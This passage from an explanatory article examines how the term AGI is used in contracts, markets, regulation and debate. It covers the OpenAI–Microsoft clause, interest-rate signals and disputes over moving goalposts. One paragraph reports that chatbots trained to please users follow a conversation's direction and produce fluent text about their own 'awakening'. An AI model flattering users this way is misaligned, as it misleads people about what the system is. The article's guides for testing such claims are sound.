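The term AGI had legal force for several years because OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, its largest backer, would have ended some of Microsoft's rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. Willison (2026) traces the clause through successive versions in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*.

| Date | What the companies agreed or announced |
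|---|---|
| July 2019 | OpenAI would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft |
| 2023 | AGI would mean systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion (reported in December 2024) |
| October 2025 | If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent panel of experts would have to verify it |
| February 2026 | The definition and the process stayed the same |
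| April 2026 | OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on its technology |

Under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft would keep its exclusive rights until AGI, and OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified that AGI had been reached. These terms gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to dispute the declaration.

That conflict no longer exists. Microsoft (2026) announced in April that its licence would run until 2032 but would no longer be exclusive. OpenAI's payments would continue until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The announcement does not mention AGI, but Willison concluded from this phrase that the clause no longer applied. In July, *Microsoft Gives Up Exclusive Rights to OpenAI Models Amid Partnership Reset* (Malik, 2026) reported another revision, but the main change it described,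 the end of exclusivity, was already in the April terms. Brockman confirmed to reporters in September that AGI was no longer a contractual trigger.

He could therefore announce the AGI era without legal consequences. Between October 2025 and April 2026, a formal declaration would have sent the question to a panel of experts, but now nobody is required to check such a claim.

### Share prices and interest rates

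Investors did not treat Huang's post as news of a new era. On the first day of trading after it, Nvidia's shares fell by 2 percent, while SoftBank's rose by 2 percent and those of CoreWeave, which rents out computing power, rose by 15 percent. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the gains went to companies that depend heavily on OpenAI, because Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, an explanation that holds whether or not Astra is AGI.

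Halperin thinks share prices are a poor signal and recommends looking at real interest rates (rates after inflation) instead. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so lenders can charge higher rates. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of expected growth adds about one point to real rates. If investors expected AI to bring growth of 10 percent a year, real rates should be near 10 percent.

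Higher rates can even make shares fall. If a share pays a fixed amount $D$ every year forever and the interest rate is $r$, its value is

$$V = \frac{D}{r}$$

A share that pays $5 a year is worth $250 at a rate of 2 percent and $50 at a rate of 10 percent. If the rate rose from 2 to 10 percent, the payments would have to grow fivefold to keep the price at $250.

Real rates have risen by three to four percentage points since 2021, and Halperin attributes part of the rise to spending on data centres. Astra added very little. He also cites the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi, who found that long-term Treasury yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average when major models came out, and did not recover for weeks. Halperin takes this to suggest that the releases disappointed investors. It could also mean that some were frightened, since he says worries about AI risk might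 lead people to buy Treasuries, which would also lower yields.

Interest rates reflect expected growth, so they are relevant to definitions of AGI based on economic effects, such as growth of 10 percent a year. But a system could match human abilities long before companies had reorganised to use it.

### Regulation and research

The declaration had no obvious regulatory effect either. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* that the American pre-release review of Astra was voluntary and that Europe has no pre-release check.

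A much narrower label did affect how OpenAI released Astra, and applying it did not require anyone to decide whether the model was AGI. Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at the "critical" level for cybersecurity in its safety framework, which means it could find and exploit unknown weaknesses in well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. Fried reports that OpenAI therefore delayed the release for more testing and limited the strongest cyber capabilities to a small group of trusted testers.

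The term AGI influences money and research. Mitchell (2024) writes in *Debates on the nature of artificial general intelligence* that large companies and governments are making important decisions based on what they think AGI will entail. A definition can also affect what people build. If it leaves out physical tasks, for example, a laboratory pursuing AGI has less reason to work on robots. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* reports that Huang has said AGI should not be the industry's true goal.

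### Have the goalposts moved?

Some people argue that AGI arrived without much notice because everyone kept raising the standard. One participant in an online exchange claimed that people in 2010 would have recognised today's models as AGI, and pointed out that the models score above the human average on IQ tests. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google and Peter Norvig of Stanford similarly argued in 2023 that language models were already general because they could do things nobody had directly trained them to do. Like Morris and colleagues, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from level of ability, and he told Musser that the first large language models were already general, though barely articulate. He thinks many people now say "AGI" when they mean superintelligence, or even when they are asking whether a machine is conscious.

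The reply in the online exchange was that there was no agreed standard in 2010. Goertzel and Pennachin had written in their 2007 book that general intelligence was not a fully well-defined term. The clearest early standard was the "employment test", which Nils Nilsson proposed in 2005 and a 2014 survey of the field adopted as a practical goal. Current agents do not pass this test, which requires AI programs to be able to do the jobs that people ordinarily do. Researchers would measure progress by the share of those jobs that machines can do acceptably.

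IQ scores are weak evidence for the first side. In 2003, Sanghi and Dowe described a program of about 960 lines, part of an undergraduate project, that beat the human average on some IQ tests. The program recognised a few common types of question and could do nothing else. The tests work reasonably well for people because someone who is good at these puzzles tends to be good at other things too, but that link does not have to hold for machines.

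Both sides are right under some of the old definitions. Today's agents have a strong claim to AGI if the term meant solving varied problems and learning to solve new ones, but not if it meant doing most paid jobs. People have also moved the standard in both directions. The critics Agüera y Arcas has in mind raised it, while Quattrociocchi and colleagues argue that academics who say AGI is already here have lowered it by changing the term's historical meaning.

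OpenAI has used more than one definition of AGI, although the wording of its Charter has not changed since at least March 2019. The company has also described AGI as AI "generally smarter than humans", and its contract with Microsoft reportedly defined AGI in terms of profits. Brockman did not choose any of these definitions in September.

Changing a test is reasonable when a system passes it without the ability the test was meant to reveal, as the 960-line program did. Adding a requirement only because a machine has met the previous one is less reasonable. Outsiders can't always tell which has happened, but they can check whether the critic stated the requirement before seeing the result and explained its purpose.

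The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving offers a kinder explanation, comparing AGI to the Bay Area as the destination of a long drive. "The Bay Area" is a clear destination from far away, but it becomes too vague on arrival, when the driver has to decide whether she meant San Francisco, Berkeley or San Jose. People who now disagree about AGI may therefore have been using the word honestly when AGI was still too far off for the differences between their definitions to matter.

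The comparison fits the performance definitions best, because a system that keeps improving at a wide range of work will approach all of their different thresholds. It fits less well with definitions that require self-set goals or changing values. A model could become better than people at every job without coming any closer to setting its own goals, so meeting that requirement may take a different kind of progress.

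### Who has to show what

Brockman's and Huang's remarks made international news within days, although neither man gave an argument for them. Critics asked what "AGI" meant and what the speakers stood to gain. The evidence came from other sources, including ARC Prize's tests with unfamiliar games.

Academics' claims about AGI get less attention but are read more closely. Chen and colleagues argued their case in *Nature* premise by premise. Their critics responded in the same way, raising look-up tables and medical tests and questioning what "sufficient" breadth means.

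Amateurs are more likely to face questions about themselves. AI forums attract posts from people convinced they have awakened a model, or drawn out a mind that its makers overlooked. Other users have written guides for them, and the better guides take the experience seriously. They explain that a chatbot trained to please people tends to follow the direction of a conversation, so hundreds of messages about awakening will produce fluent and consistent text about awakening. They suggest starting a new session with no memory of the user, presenting the idea as someone else's, and asking what is wrong with it.

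The blogger behind the document task did something like this by asking GPT-5 for objections, and then accepted them and withdrew the claim that AGI had arrived. By some standards the amateur behaved better than the executives:

| Who made the claim | Definition offered | Can others check the evidence? |
|---|---|---|
| Brockman and Huang | None | Largely, because outsiders can test Astra |
| Chen and colleagues | Sufficient breadth and depth, with no exact threshold | Largely, because the results they cite are public |
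| dosanko_tousan | Four requirements | No, because the prompt is private and there is no transcript |

Some of the difference in treatment is justified, because a model that thousands of strangers can test deserves more attention than one private session, whoever is speaking. But a speaker's position cannot replace a definition, and Huang should be asked, as the blogger was, whether the system met any stated standard.

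### Dropping the word or keeping it

In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) make much of the case against treating AGI as a technical term. They argue that intelligence is a "thick" concept, meaning that calling something intelligent both describes and evaluates it. Anyone who defines AGI therefore has to decide which abilities are worth having. OpenAI's Charter prioritises economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues, who proposed the levels of AGI, reject that choice but leave out physical tasks, even though these are no harder to measure. The "coffee test" does include a physical task, since it requires a machine to enter an ordinary American home and make coffee.

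Blili-Hamelin and colleagues consider such disagreement legitimate because people have different values. They worry that companies present choices about how to define AGI as technical and make them for everyone else. They want more people to help decide what kinds of machine intelligence are worth building. Someone who accepts their argument could go further and stop using the term AGI, since a claim about a specific ability, such as finding software flaws, involves far fewer hidden value judgements. Even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term".

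AGI is a thick concept, like health, and is useful in a similar way. People disagree about whether a contented man with a bad knee is healthy, but nobody proposes abolishing the word. Doctors use it for their general aim and use more exact terms when choosing a treatment. Goertzel recalls that in the 1990s anyone who talked about building thinking machines seemed like "a nutcase", and the term AGI later gave those researchers a shared aim. It also lets people ask, before any particular test exists, what would happen if machines could do nearly everything people can.

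Dropping the term AGI would probably not end the confusion, because "superintelligence" is already replacing it in some arguments and is no easier to define. A workable compromise is to keep AGI as the name of a research aim and a subject of debate, but to use it in contracts, laws and announcements only if they also state what to measure and what result would count.
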